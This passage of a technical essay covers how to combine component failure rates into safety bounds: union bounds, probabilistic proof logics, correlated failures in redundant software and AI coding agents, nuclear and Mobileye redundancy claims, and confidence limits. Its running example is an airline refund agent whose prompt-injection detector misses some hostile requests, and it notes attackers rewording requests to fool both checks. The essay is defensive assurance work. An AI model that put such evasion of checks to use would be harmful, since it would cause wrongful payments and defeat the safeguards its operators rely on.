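| Functional | While the robot moves | No collisions or excessive force | Stops when a resident enters the corridor |

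Each layer's guarantee serves as an assumption for the next layer. Bensalem and colleagues argue that three layers are the minimum because the information each one needs becomes available at a different time. They say a design with fewer layers either leaves one kind of safety unchecked or still contains the same three stages. This argument is persuasive for a robot, but it is less clear that a refund agent needs a third layer, since it has no movement to control.

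They give four formulas for the chance that all three layers keep their guarantees, and illustrate them with success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92:

| Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Sum of the three success rates, minus 2 | 0.770 |
| B2 | B1 plus the chance that each pair of layers fails together (0.02 for each of three pairs) | 0.830 |
| B3 | B2 minus the chance that all three fail together (0.004) | 0.826 |
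| B4 | Chain rule: 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | 0.857 |

B1 is the union bound. B2 is an upper bound, although the paper presents it as a tighter lower bound. If all three layers fail in a run, B1 subtracts that run three times, once for each layer, and B2 adds it back three times, once for each pair, so B2 counts it as safe. The paper's figures show the error, since B2 is higher than the exact result from B3. A valid lower bound can add back only two of the three pairs, which gives 0.810.

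B3 and B4 are both exact, so they should agree for any one system. They differ here because the illustrative inputs describe two different systems. With the pair rates used in B3, the operational layer would work in 91.6 percent of the runs where the user layer works, but B4 uses 94 percent. To get 94 percent, those two layers would have to fail together in 4.3 percent of runs instead of 2. A developer who took each input from a different study could easily make the same mistake, and the result would still look plausible.

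A weak layer is also hard to make up for. In the example, if the operational layer's success rate drops to 0.75, B1 falls to 0.62, and raising the other two layers' rates to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73. No improvement to those two layers can make all three succeed in more than 75 percent of runs.

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate these inputs reliably for real agents. Standard sampling theory assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, but each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, and the same instruction can produce different plans. If several layers use the same language model, one weakness can make them fail together. Existing statistical methods handle some of these problems, but none handles all of them. Changing the model also means estimating every rate again. The paper therefore calls its formulas "a principled certification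 target rather than deployable certificates".

The union bound remains valid when failures are related, but it is hard to get trustworthy rates to put into it. B1 needs the fewest rates because it uses only each layer's own success rate, and Bensalem and colleagues consider it the most realistic option in the near term.

### Error budgets inside a proof

Computer scientists have built the union bound into the rules of formal proof. In Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, a proved statement has the form

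⊢_β *c* : Φ ⟹ Ψ

It means that if program *c* starts in a state where Φ is true, then Ψ is true when *c* finishes, except with probability at most β. If one step fails with probability at most β₁ and the next with probability at most β₂, the rule for running them in sequence gives a total of at most β₁ + β₂. For a loop that runs at most *k* times, with a failure probability of at most β each time, the total is at most *k* × β. For programs that make no random choices, setting β to zero gives Hoare logic, a standard system for proving programs correct.

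One example is a program that protects privacy by adding random noise to the scores of several candidates and then picking the highest. To keep the total failure probability at 5 percent with 100 candidates, the proof allows each candidate a failure probability of 0.05 percent. This smaller allowance loosens the limit on how large the noise can be, but the limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

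The logic also handles an adversary who chooses each question after seeing the previous answers, because the program draws its own noise from a known distribution that the adversary can't change. The airline's translator lacks this protection. Its 0.6 percent came from a fixed set of test items, and a customer who rewords a request after each refusal may find wording that fails much more often.

Barthe and colleagues' logic can't make use of independence. *Higher-order probabilistic adversarial computations* (2021) extended the approach to programs that pass functions to one another, and *Error Credits* (Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more flexible way to track the error budget. In its logic, Eris, a proof starts with error credits that can be split, saved or spent. Spending a credit of ε allows the proof to assume that an event with probability at most ε does not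 happen.

*Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a program draws 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The proof starts with a credit of 1/2, uses 1/4 to rule out a 0, and keeps the other 1/4 for later steps.

Eris can also give different outcomes different amounts of credit, as long as the average stays within the budget. Suppose the airline's sessions have between one and nine requests, with every length equally likely. The average length is five, so a budget of 5 × 0.96, or 4.8 percent, is enough, whereas budgeting for the longest session would require 9 × 0.96, or about 8.6 percent. *Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2025) later extended these methods to programs whose parts run at the same time, and Liu and colleagues'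 paper extended them to samples from continuous distributions.

### Checks before adding

Most mistakes with the union bound happen before the addition. The airline could get each entry wrong in a different way:

| Check | Possible mistake | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Same unit | Adding the 36% miss rate, which is a share of hostile requests | Use 0.36% of all requests |
| Same population | Using a 0.6% false approval rate from a test where a third of answers were unsupported, when half of the airline's are | Use 0.9%, if the translator's error rate on unsupported answers is unchanged |
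| Same harm | Adding the 495 daily false alarms, which delay customers but don't cause wrongful payments | Report them separately |
| No gap between promise and assumption | Treating statements that match the text as true | Check the flight records, or add a rate for false claims |

A risk can be stated over a period of time instead of per request. Hampus and Nyberg, who work on verifying probabilistic contracts, give the example of a requirement that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours be less than 0.05. Adding that figure to a per-request rate requires knowing how many requests the system handles in 10,000 hours.

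Hampus and Nyberg say the key to verifying a system through its parts is showing that the component specifications together imply the system specification. That means tracing every route to the harm and confirming that some figure in the sum covers it. At the airline, this would also reveal that the 0.36 percent leaves out the clerk's mistaken approvals. At the one-in-ten rate assumed earlier, those approvals would add about six requests a day.

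### Whether the sum is too pessimistic

Developers often object that adding failure rates makes a system look worse than it is. Aguirre and colleagues agree that the union bound can be far too loose when failures tend to happen together. For example, the care robot would miss an 80 percent target under B1, which gives 77 percent, even though B3 puts its actual success rate at 82.6 percent.

With *n* parts, overlap can make the sum at most *n* times the true chance of at least one failure, because that chance is at least the largest single rate and the sum is at most *n* times that rate. With two parts, the sum is at most twice the true value. For the airline's translator and detector, it is at most 1.6 times the true value, which lies between 60 and 96. With 100 parts, the sum could be 100 times the true value, so measuring the overlap would be much more worthwhile.

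For the airline, counting every missed attack as a wrongful payment is probably a bigger source of pessimism. If only one missed attack in four led to a wrongful payment, the detector would contribute 9 a day instead of 36, and the total would fall to 69. The sum also overstates the risk when one part backs up another, so that harm occurs only if both fail. That arrangement needs a different calculation.

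The airline can make each of these adjustments once it has collected the evidence about the system that the adjustment needs. Until then, 96 is a safe upper limit for the two failures included in it, but not for all wrongful payments. Customers who lie about a cancellation and mistakes by the clerk could add another 56 a day, so the total can still be too low even though it looks pessimistic.

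## Multiplying risks when one part backs up another

Adding failure rates suits a system in which any single failure causes harm. A nuclear reactor's protection system can instead have two parts that can each shut the reactor down. Harm then requires both to fail on the same demand, meaning an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. If each part fails once in 1,000 demands, multiplying the rates gives one joint failure in a million demands, but this is valid only if the two parts fail independently.

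The exact rule is

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails given A fails)

The last factor is 1 in 1,000 only if A's failure gives no information about whether B will fail. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the rate at which both fail could be anything from zero to the smaller of the two individual rates. Here that upper limit is 1 in 1,000, so the backup might add no protection.

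### Demands that are hard for both parts

Suppose 1 percent of demands are hard, and parts A and B each fail on one hard demand in ten and never on an easy one. Each part then has an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Even if A and B fail independently on any given hard demand, they fail together on 1 percent of hard demands, or 1 in 10,000 of all demands. This is a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates, because A fails only on hard demands, where B's chance of failing is 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000.

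Eckhardt and Lee modelled this effect in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to parts built in different ways. Littlewood and Rushby give the resulting formula:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A is the chance that a program developed like A fails on a particular demand, and θ_B is the same chance for B. The covariance measures how much θ_A and θ_B rise and fall together from one demand to another. In the example it is 0.000099, which is 99 times the product, 0.000001. If the demands that are hard for A were easy for B, the covariance would be negative and the joint rate would be lower than the product. Engineers hope for this when they build a backup on a different principle, but they rarely know the covariance.

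The best-known experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities worked separately from the same specification, each writing a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

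In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115 shared failures, but there were 429. Writing the programs in different languages did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs in which the two programs used different languages and each failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

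Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle containing them. Many programs instead calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger when the points are nearly in a line.

Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues had the programs vote in groups of three, so that a group failed only if at least two of its members did. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have fallen below one. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times, so voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but not those that programs shared.

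Multiplying two parts' failure rates assumes that the parts fail independently, which is hard to establish by testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the very low failure rates such software needs. To show with 95 percent confidence that two parts fail together at most once in a million demands, a tester needs about three million demands without a joint failure. A tester with that record can claim the joint rate directly, without multiplying.

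### When the backup may be perfect

Sizewell B's assessors required the software-based protection system to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Its hard-wired backup might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby found that the risks of two such systems can be multiplied if the number used for the backup is its probability of imperfection (the chance that it contains at least one critical fault) instead of its failure rate.

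Call the software system A and the hard-wired one B. Let *p*_A be the chance that A fails on a random demand and *p*_B the chance that B is imperfect, and suppose for now that both numbers are known. The proof has four steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect). The two sides are equal in the worst case, where an imperfect B fails every time A does.
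2. By the chain rule, the right-hand side equals P(A fails given B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).
3. Whether B has a fault somewhere in its design does not depend on which demand arrives. With *p*_A already known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails this time, so P(A fails given B is imperfect) = *p*_A.
4. Therefore P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

Step 3 would not work if "B is imperfect" were replaced with "B fails on this demand", because B's failure would suggest that the demand is hard. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) explain the difference with two urns. One holds every demand that could arise, and the other holds every program that B's development process could have produced. Drawing a demand on which A fails does not change the chance of drawing a faulty program.

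"Has a valid proof" could not replace "is perfect" either, because step 1 needs a property that rules out failure altogether. The value of *p*_B must therefore account for doubts about the specification.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100 as a deliberately cautious probability of imperfection. With Sizewell B's requirement for the software, this gives

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

or one failure in 100,000 demands. If 1 in 100 were the backup's failure rate and nobody knew how the failures were related, the best available bound would be 1 in 1,000. The same figure supports a claim a hundred times stronger when it is a probability of imperfection.

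Like the doubt about the airline's engine, this figure is an average over two possibilities, not a steady rate. If we ignore hardware breakdowns, a plant with a perfect backup will never have a joint failure, while a plant with an imperfect backup might have one every 1,000 demands.

### Linked doubts about the two numbers

In practice an assessor knows neither number for certain, and the doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, which would give reason to doubt B as well.

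Suppose the assessor considers two situations equally likely. If the developers understood the requirements, A fails on 0.02 percent of demands and B has a 0.2 percent chance of being imperfect. If they did not, the figures are 0.18 and 1.8 percent. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average of the products is 1.64 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 from multiplying the averages.

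Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links can arise only from something the two parts share, such as a sensor or a misunderstood requirement. They add a third number, *C*, for the chance of a common fault, and assume that such a fault makes both parts fail on every demand. If *C* absorbs all the dependence between the doubts, then

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates, assuming no common fault. They suggest a *C* of 1 in 100,000, which is also the recommended limit for claims about common-cause faults in British civil nuclear systems. The excess in the example above, 0.64 in 100,000, fits within it.

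| *C* | A's failure rate | B's probability of imperfection | Bound for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ result is the worked example in *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*. Between the top and bottom rows, the product P_A × P_B shrinks a thousandfold, but the bound only halves because *C* soon makes up nearly all of it. At that point, a developer gains more from examining the shared sensors and requirements than from another proof about B. Littlewood and Rushby concede that *C* is crude, since it combines the chance of a real common fault with an allowance for linked beliefs. The chance of a real common fault alone might be as low as 1 in 10 million.

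### A backup that is nearly perfect

Years of operation without a failure are weak evidence that a backup is perfect, because one that fails once in a billion demands would almost certainly have the same record. Zhao and colleagues found earlier that, under the most cautious assumptions, even an endless run of successes need not raise confidence in perfection.

They therefore call a part "quasi-perfect" if its failure rate is no higher than some tiny number ε. If *p*_B is now the chance that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

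P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − *p*_B) + *p*_A × *p*_B

The extra term covers the case where B is quasi-perfect but its rare failures all happen when A fails too. When ε is zero, the formula reduces to Littlewood and Rushby's.

To keep most of the benefit of multiplying, ε has to be well below the target for the whole system. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a reactor that makes two demands a year for 50 years. A backup with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99 percent chance of getting through all 100 demands, but with the Sizewell figures, setting ε to that rate would raise the bound from 1 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000.

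Failure-free tests now increase confidence that B is quasi-perfect. In one of Zhao and colleagues' illustrations, the upper limit on the chance that B is not quasi-perfect falls from 10 percent to 2.5 percent after 100,000 demands without a failure. They call such growth in confidence modest for realistic amounts of testing.

They also extend a rule by Littlewood and Povyakalo, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", which doesn't require the doubts to be independent. Suppose ε is 1 in 10 million, and an assessor is 95 percent confident that A fails less than once in 100,000 demands and 95 percent confident that *p*_B is below 1 in 100. The assessor can then be 90 percent confident that the system fails less than twice in 10 million demands. Yet the system's average failure rate could be as high as 5 percent, because nothing rules out a 5 percent chance that both parts are useless. If the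 assessor is also certain that A's rate is below 1 in 1,000 and *p*_B is below 1 in 10, the limit on the average drops to about 5 in a million.

### Unwanted shutdowns and monitors

A backup that can shut a reactor down can also do so for no reason. Dangerous failures require both parts to fail, but either part alone can cause an unwanted shutdown, so those rates add. Littlewood and Rushby bound the total risk per unit of time by

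*c*₁ × *d* × (*C* + P_A × P_B) + *c*_A × F_A + *c*_B × F_B × P_B′

where *d* is the rate of real demands, *c*₁ is the cost of missing one, and *c*_A and *c*_B are the costs of an unwanted shutdown by each part. F_A is the rate at which A causes unwanted shutdowns, F_B is the same rate for B if B has a fault of that kind, and P_B′ is the chance that it does.

With two demands a year and a bound of 2 in 100,000, a missed demand happens about once in 25,000 years. Suppose B has a 1 in 100 chance of a fault that would shut the reactor down needlessly once a year. That adds an expected 0.01 unwanted shutdowns a year, 250 times the rate of missed demands. The trade is still worthwhile if a missed demand does vastly more harm than an unwanted shutdown.

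Because an aircraft can't just stop in flight, its designers can pair a complex system with a simple monitor whose alarm signals other systems or the pilots to take over. Aviation guidelines allow a highly assured monitor to partly compensate for a less rigorously developed main system. The rate of undetected failures is at most M + F × P, where F is the main system's failure rate, P is the monitor's probability of imperfection, and M is the rate of failures from anything the two share. Littlewood and Rushby consider even a modest P of 1 in 1,000 very useful. However, two incidents they describe show that a monitor can meet its specification and still not help.

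In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer's commands were correct, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that unit's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, so the backup depended on a correct diagnosis of the system it was backing up.

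On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The plane had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor's alarm triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

Littlewood and Rushby conclude that an assessor should not include this kind of error in the probability of imperfection. How well a sensor reading indicates real danger varies from one occasion to the next, so the error needs its own failure rate.

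### Why the airline's gate does not qualify

The airline might try to apply the theorem with its detector as A and its proved engine as B. Hostile requests that the detector misses make up 0.36 percent of traffic, and the doubt about the engine is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives 3.6 in a million, or about one wrongful refund a month instead of 36 a day.

This is wrong because the engine does not back up the detector. Even a perfect engine approves a refund based on a false cancellation, so step 1 of the proof fails.

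The whole gate, meaning the translator and engine together, is the part that might stop such an attack. But the gate has no chance of being perfect. If its translator performs like Amazon's, the gate wrongly approves about 1.8 percent of unsupported requests, so its probability of imperfection is 1. The theorem then gives 36 × 1, or 36 a day, the same as before.

Multiplying the failure rates instead (36 percent by 1.8 percent) would predict less than one successful attack a day. That assumes the two parts fail independently, but both read the same text, and an attacker has reason to look for wording that fools both. The 1.8 percent also comes from a test without attackers. If it held for hostile requests, the smaller-rate rule would allow up to 1.8 successful attacks a day. Until the airline measures how its gate handles attacks that the detector misses, it should keep the figure of 36 a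 day.

A separate check could qualify, such as a short program that runs just before payment, ignores everything the customer wrote, and blocks any refund for a cancelled flight unless the airline's own records show the cancellation. Someone could prove the program correct and compare its few rules with the policy. If a 1 in 1,000 chance remains that the program is wrong, and the rest of the system makes at most 96 wrongful approvals a day that rely on a false cancellation, the average number of such approvals falls to about one every ten days. As at Sizewell B, this figure averages two cases, a very likely zero and an unlikely 96 a day.

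The records can be wrong too, and their accuracy varies from flight to flight, so they need their own failure rate. If they showed a false cancellation for one request in 10,000, up to one wrongful refund a day could still get through, ten times the number obtained by multiplying the risks. Records that lag behind events would also block refunds to honest customers, which is the equivalent of an unwanted shutdown.

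### Mobileye's multiplied sensing errors

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has made a prominent claim that combines a proof with multiplied error rates. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that define safe distances and how a car must respond when a distance becomes unsafe, and argued mathematically that a car following the rules will never cause an accident, given assumptions such as limits on how hard other cars brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used a theorem prover to verify the absence of collisions, but only for motion along the road, not sideways.

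The driving rules work only if the car perceives its surroundings correctly, so the total risk is the sensing error rate plus whatever risk remains in the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted at most one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours, and testing for that directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. They proposed three sensing subsystems that use different technologies and decide by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous.

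They did not assume full independence. Their condition is that, for any two subsystems,

P(both err) ≤ *c* × P(one errs) × P(the other errs)

Independent errors satisfy this with *c* equal to 1, and a larger *c* allows some dependence. The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three possible pairs, so if each subsystem misses dangers with probability at most *p*, the union bound gives 3*cp*². The same reasoning applies to "ghosts", dangers that are not there but could make the car brake suddenly. The total is

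P(dangerous sensing error) ≤ 6*cp*²

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 100,000 examples are enough to validate each subsystem, instead of a billion.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on *c*. With *p* at 1 in 100,000, the bound is 6*c* in 10 billion, which meets the target only if *c* is below about 1.7. Testing each subsystem separately measures *p* but not *c*, which could be as high as 100,000 if the subsystems always err together. In the earlier example, where 1 percent of demands were hard for both parts, *c* was 100, which would put the bound at 60 times the target. Confirming by direct testing that *c* is below 1.7 would take about 18 billion hours, more testing time than the method was supposed to save.

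Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons instead of a measured *c*. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog and snow affect both cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), but cameras tend to miss objects and lidar tends to report objects that aren't there. These are good reasons to expect *c* to be far below 100,000, but they are not evidence that it is below 1.7, and an unusual object lying low on the road might be hard for every sensor to detect. Yoshida (2018) raised the practical version of this problem in *Can Mobileye Validate 'True Redundancy'?*, asking how anyone could be sure that the sensors were reporting accurately and how Mobileye would validate the car's safety.

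Mobileye's later public statements rest on a stronger assumption than the original paper. On its current safety page, the company describes two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other radar and lidar, and treats the chance that both miss a critical object as "the product" of their separate chances, without the factor *c*. It also sets a goal of "zero events" for failures of the driving rules, which the proof supports only as far as its assumptions hold.

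Mobileye's *AV safety demands True Redundancy* quotes Shashua, the chief executive, comparing the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. Different software does make a simultaneous crash unlikely, but a shared cause, such as falling into water, can still disable both phones. Mobileye also says that validating the subsystems separately could take tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions. If two subsystems each fail in one hour out of 32,000 and are exactly independent, they fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, but if their dependence is unknown, they could fail together as often as once in 32,000 hours.

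Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives using only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. This is evidence that each subsystem can work alone and so back up the other, but it doesn't show how often both would fail in the same situation.

*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) introduced a newer approach. According to AEE Mobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, it requires the average time between system failures to be at least as long as for human drivers, and it forbids unreasonable risks, with the provider disclosing where it draws that line. For decisions that are not a simple yes or no, such as where the lane is, Mobileye's investor slides describe a design that replaces the majority vote with a "guardian", which checks the main system's answer and switches to a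 fallback if the answer is invalid. A wrong result then requires at least two of the main system, the guardian and the fallback to fail. According to the slides, the error is proportional to the square of the individual failure rate, provided the failures are independent.

That assumption is easier to replace with a measurement if the target is human-level safety. The 2017 paper puts the human rate of fatal accidents at about one in a million hours. Showing that two subsystems fail together no more often than that would take about three million hours of driving without a joint failure, or 90 million miles at 30 miles an hour. Mobileye says it can draw on billions of miles of data from customers' cars. If enough of those recordings include radar and lidar as well as video, the company could run both subsystems on them and count the joint failures.

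## Allowing for doubt about the numbers

Mobileye would need about three million hours without a joint failure to support a rate of one in a million. The factor of three comes from a short calculation. If a system fails independently on a share *p* of occasions, its chance of getting through *n* occasions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives

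*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, because a system with any higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95 percent of such tests. For 99 percent confidence the factor is 4.6.

### The limit on ARc's error rate

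When a test does produce errors, the upper limit is the error rate that would produce that many errors or fewer only 5 percent of the time. ARc, Amazon's translation service, made 10 false approvals in 1,689 decisions, or 0.6 percent. If the decisions were independent, the limit would be about 1.0 percent. An airline whose translator had this record should allow for 100 false approvals a day rather than 60.

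The decisions were not independent, because the test had 563 items and ARc judged each one three times. If every repeat had given the same verdict as the first run, the test would amount to 563 decisions with three or four errors. With four errors, the upper limit is 1.6 percent, or about 160 false approvals a day. The right limit probably lies between 1.0 and 1.6 percent. The error rate on unsupported answers is even less certain. The measured rate was 1.8 percent, but the upper limit is 3.0 percent if the decisions were independent and about 4.9 percent if the repeats added no information.

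Doubt about independence can also grow as a test goes on. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses a model in which each outcome can depend on the one before. Under its cautious assumptions, an assessor who gives any weight to the idea that successes come in runs will eventually lose confidence in every upper limit as successes accumulate, because a very long run of them starts to look like evidence that the tests keep repeating one another.

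The airline can add the upper limits for its translator and detector, but the chances that each limit is wrong also add. If each limit has 95 percent confidence, their sum has only 90 percent. For 95 percent overall, the airline can use a 97.5 percent limit for each part. The translator's limit becomes 1.09 percent, assuming its decisions are independent. If the detector's miss rate came from 100 test attacks, it could be as high as 46 percent of hostile requests, or 0.46 percent of all requests. The total is 1.55 percent, or 155 bad requests a day instead of 96.

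### When the limit itself may be wrong

A confidence limit accounts only for chance variation in sampling. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a system that handles 4,602 test demands without a failure. This supports 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided that the test oracle, which decides whether each result was right, never makes a mistake and that the test demands occur with the same frequencies as in real use.

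Bishop and colleagues became interested in the remaining doubt because of the Sizewell B reactor. Its software was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and the assessors settled for once in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues recall that, at one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were reasonably confident in the stronger figure, they could treat the weaker one as certain.

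To test that reasoning, suppose an assessor believes there is a probability *x* that the failure rate exceeds *y*. In the worst case, the rate is exactly *y* if the assessor is right and 100 percent if the assessor is wrong. Therefore

P(failure on the next demand) ≤ (1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*

For this to come to 1 in 1,000 when *y* is 1 in 10,000, *x* can be at most about 0.0009, so the assessor must be at least 99.91 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Someone who is 99 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 can claim only about 1 in 100, and lowering *y* to 1 in 10 million would hardly change that.

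The airline applies the same rule to its proved engine with *y* equal to zero, so only the doubt, *x*, remains. For a tested part, doubt about the assumptions can easily exceed the measured rate. If an assessor sees a 2 percent chance that the oracle or the choice of demands was wrong in the 4,602-demand test, confidence in the 0.1 percent limit falls from 99 to about 97 percent, and the cautious bound rises from about 1.1 to about 3.1 percent.

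Past assessments suggest that such doubts are reasonable. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how expensive advance assessments can go badly wrong. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) calls analyses of this kind "so often wrong". These two disasters make a value of 1 in 1,000 for *x* hard to defend for a new kind of system, although *x* cannot be estimated from them.

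The rule is conservative because it assumes that the system fails every time if the limit is wrong, which a few successes would rule out. Bishop and colleagues calculated how the bound falls as the system handles more demands without failing, for an assessor who starts out 99 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.05 percent. The last two columns are for assessors who also assigned some prior probability to the system having no faults.

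| Further demands without a failure | No belief in perfection | 50% chance of perfection | 90% chance of perfection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% | 1.02% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 0.085% | 0.060% | 0.040% |
| 100 | 0.054% | 0.028% | 0.008% |
| 1,000 | 0.050% | 0.019% | 0.003% |

Ten successes remove most of the penalty. But without some belief in perfection, the bound never falls below the original 0.05 percent. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to justify a belief in perfection than a belief in a tiny failure rate, because a simple design and formal verification directly support a belief in perfection. So a proof makes later testing more valuable. The demands in the table must be new, since an assessor who has already used them to reach 99 percent confidence would be counting them twice.

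### When real traffic differs from the test

A similar formula applies when some inputs fall outside the conditions that a test covered. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, call the covered conditions the target application scope. Since nobody can test representatively for everything outside that scope, they assume that the system always fails there:

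P(unsafe failure) ≤ *p*_test × (1 − *p*_out) + *p*_out

Here *p*_test is the upper limit from testing and *p*_out is the share of uses outside the scope. Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on German roads and may miss at most 0.2 percent of them. A car might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. If the developers estimate from fleet data that such cases make up 0.05 percent of uses, testing has to show a miss rate of at most about 0.15 percent. At the required 99.99 percent confidence, a test with 100,000 images could include at most 148 misses under the original limit, but only about 105 under the stricter one.

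The algebra matches *x* + *y* − *xy*, but the two formulas describe different situations. Kläs and colleagues' 0.05 percent is a share of real uses, so some cars will meet unfamiliar signs every day. Bishop and colleagues' *x* is the chance that the limit is wrong, in which case it is wrong on every demand. A developer could face both problems and would then have to allow for both.

If 2 percent of the airline's requests arrived in a language missing from its translator's test, the formula would give 0.6 × 0.98 + 2, or about 2.6 percent. That is 259 false approvals a day instead of 60. The real number would almost certainly be lower, but the airline could not say by how much. It would do better to identify those requests and send them to the clerk. Kläs and colleagues want developers to account for this kind of check during operation when they calculate the risk.

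They also treat *p*_out as growing over time, because roads and signs change after the test. They estimate it by combining fleet data with expert judgement, since statistics alone can rarely provide an estimate.

### Proof and testing as two lines of support

An assessor who doubts one kind of evidence can ask for another. A British defence standard suggested supporting a claim with both a proof and statistical tests. Engineers call this a multi-legged argument. If the two legs were fully independent and each left a 12 percent doubt, the combined doubt would be 12 percent of 12 percent, or 1.4 percent.

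*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examines what happens when the doubts are linked. In its model, an assessor wants to know whether a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and learns that a proof succeeded and the tests found no failures. A wrong specification undermines the proof and a faulty oracle undermines the tests, but an assessor who doubts the specification has reason to doubt the oracle too. The table gives the assessor's remaining doubt about the claim in four of the paper's examples, each with different starting beliefs.

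| Tests without a failure | Doubt with proof alone | Doubt with tests alone | Doubt with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,602 | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| 4,602 | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 10,006 | 3.4% | 0.04% | 3.3% |
| 19,921 | 33.0% | 29.2% | 33.0% |

In the first row, the second line of support removes almost two-thirds of the doubt, but leaves three times as much as multiplication would give. In the second row, adding the proof to the tests helps only a little. In the third, a successful proof lowers the assessor's confidence from 99.96 to 96.71 percent. In the last row, nearly 20,000 successful tests add less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the confidence from the proof.

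In the third row, a successful proof raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04 to 3.7 percent. The assessor initially gives the software less than a 1 percent chance of being free of faults, so a proof that it has none is unexpected. The model also assumes, to be cautious, that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds, so success is evidence that the specification is wrong.

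Littlewood and Wright say some of the starting beliefs in this example look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would reason this way. But the mechanism does occur in practice. In the Dafny experiment, a 99 percent pass rate was a reason to examine more closely what the proofs had established.

If the airline's engineers take the expected answers for their tests from the specification, an outdated refund rule in it will pass both the proof and the tests. The tests can expose that mistake if clerks work out the answers from the current policy instead.

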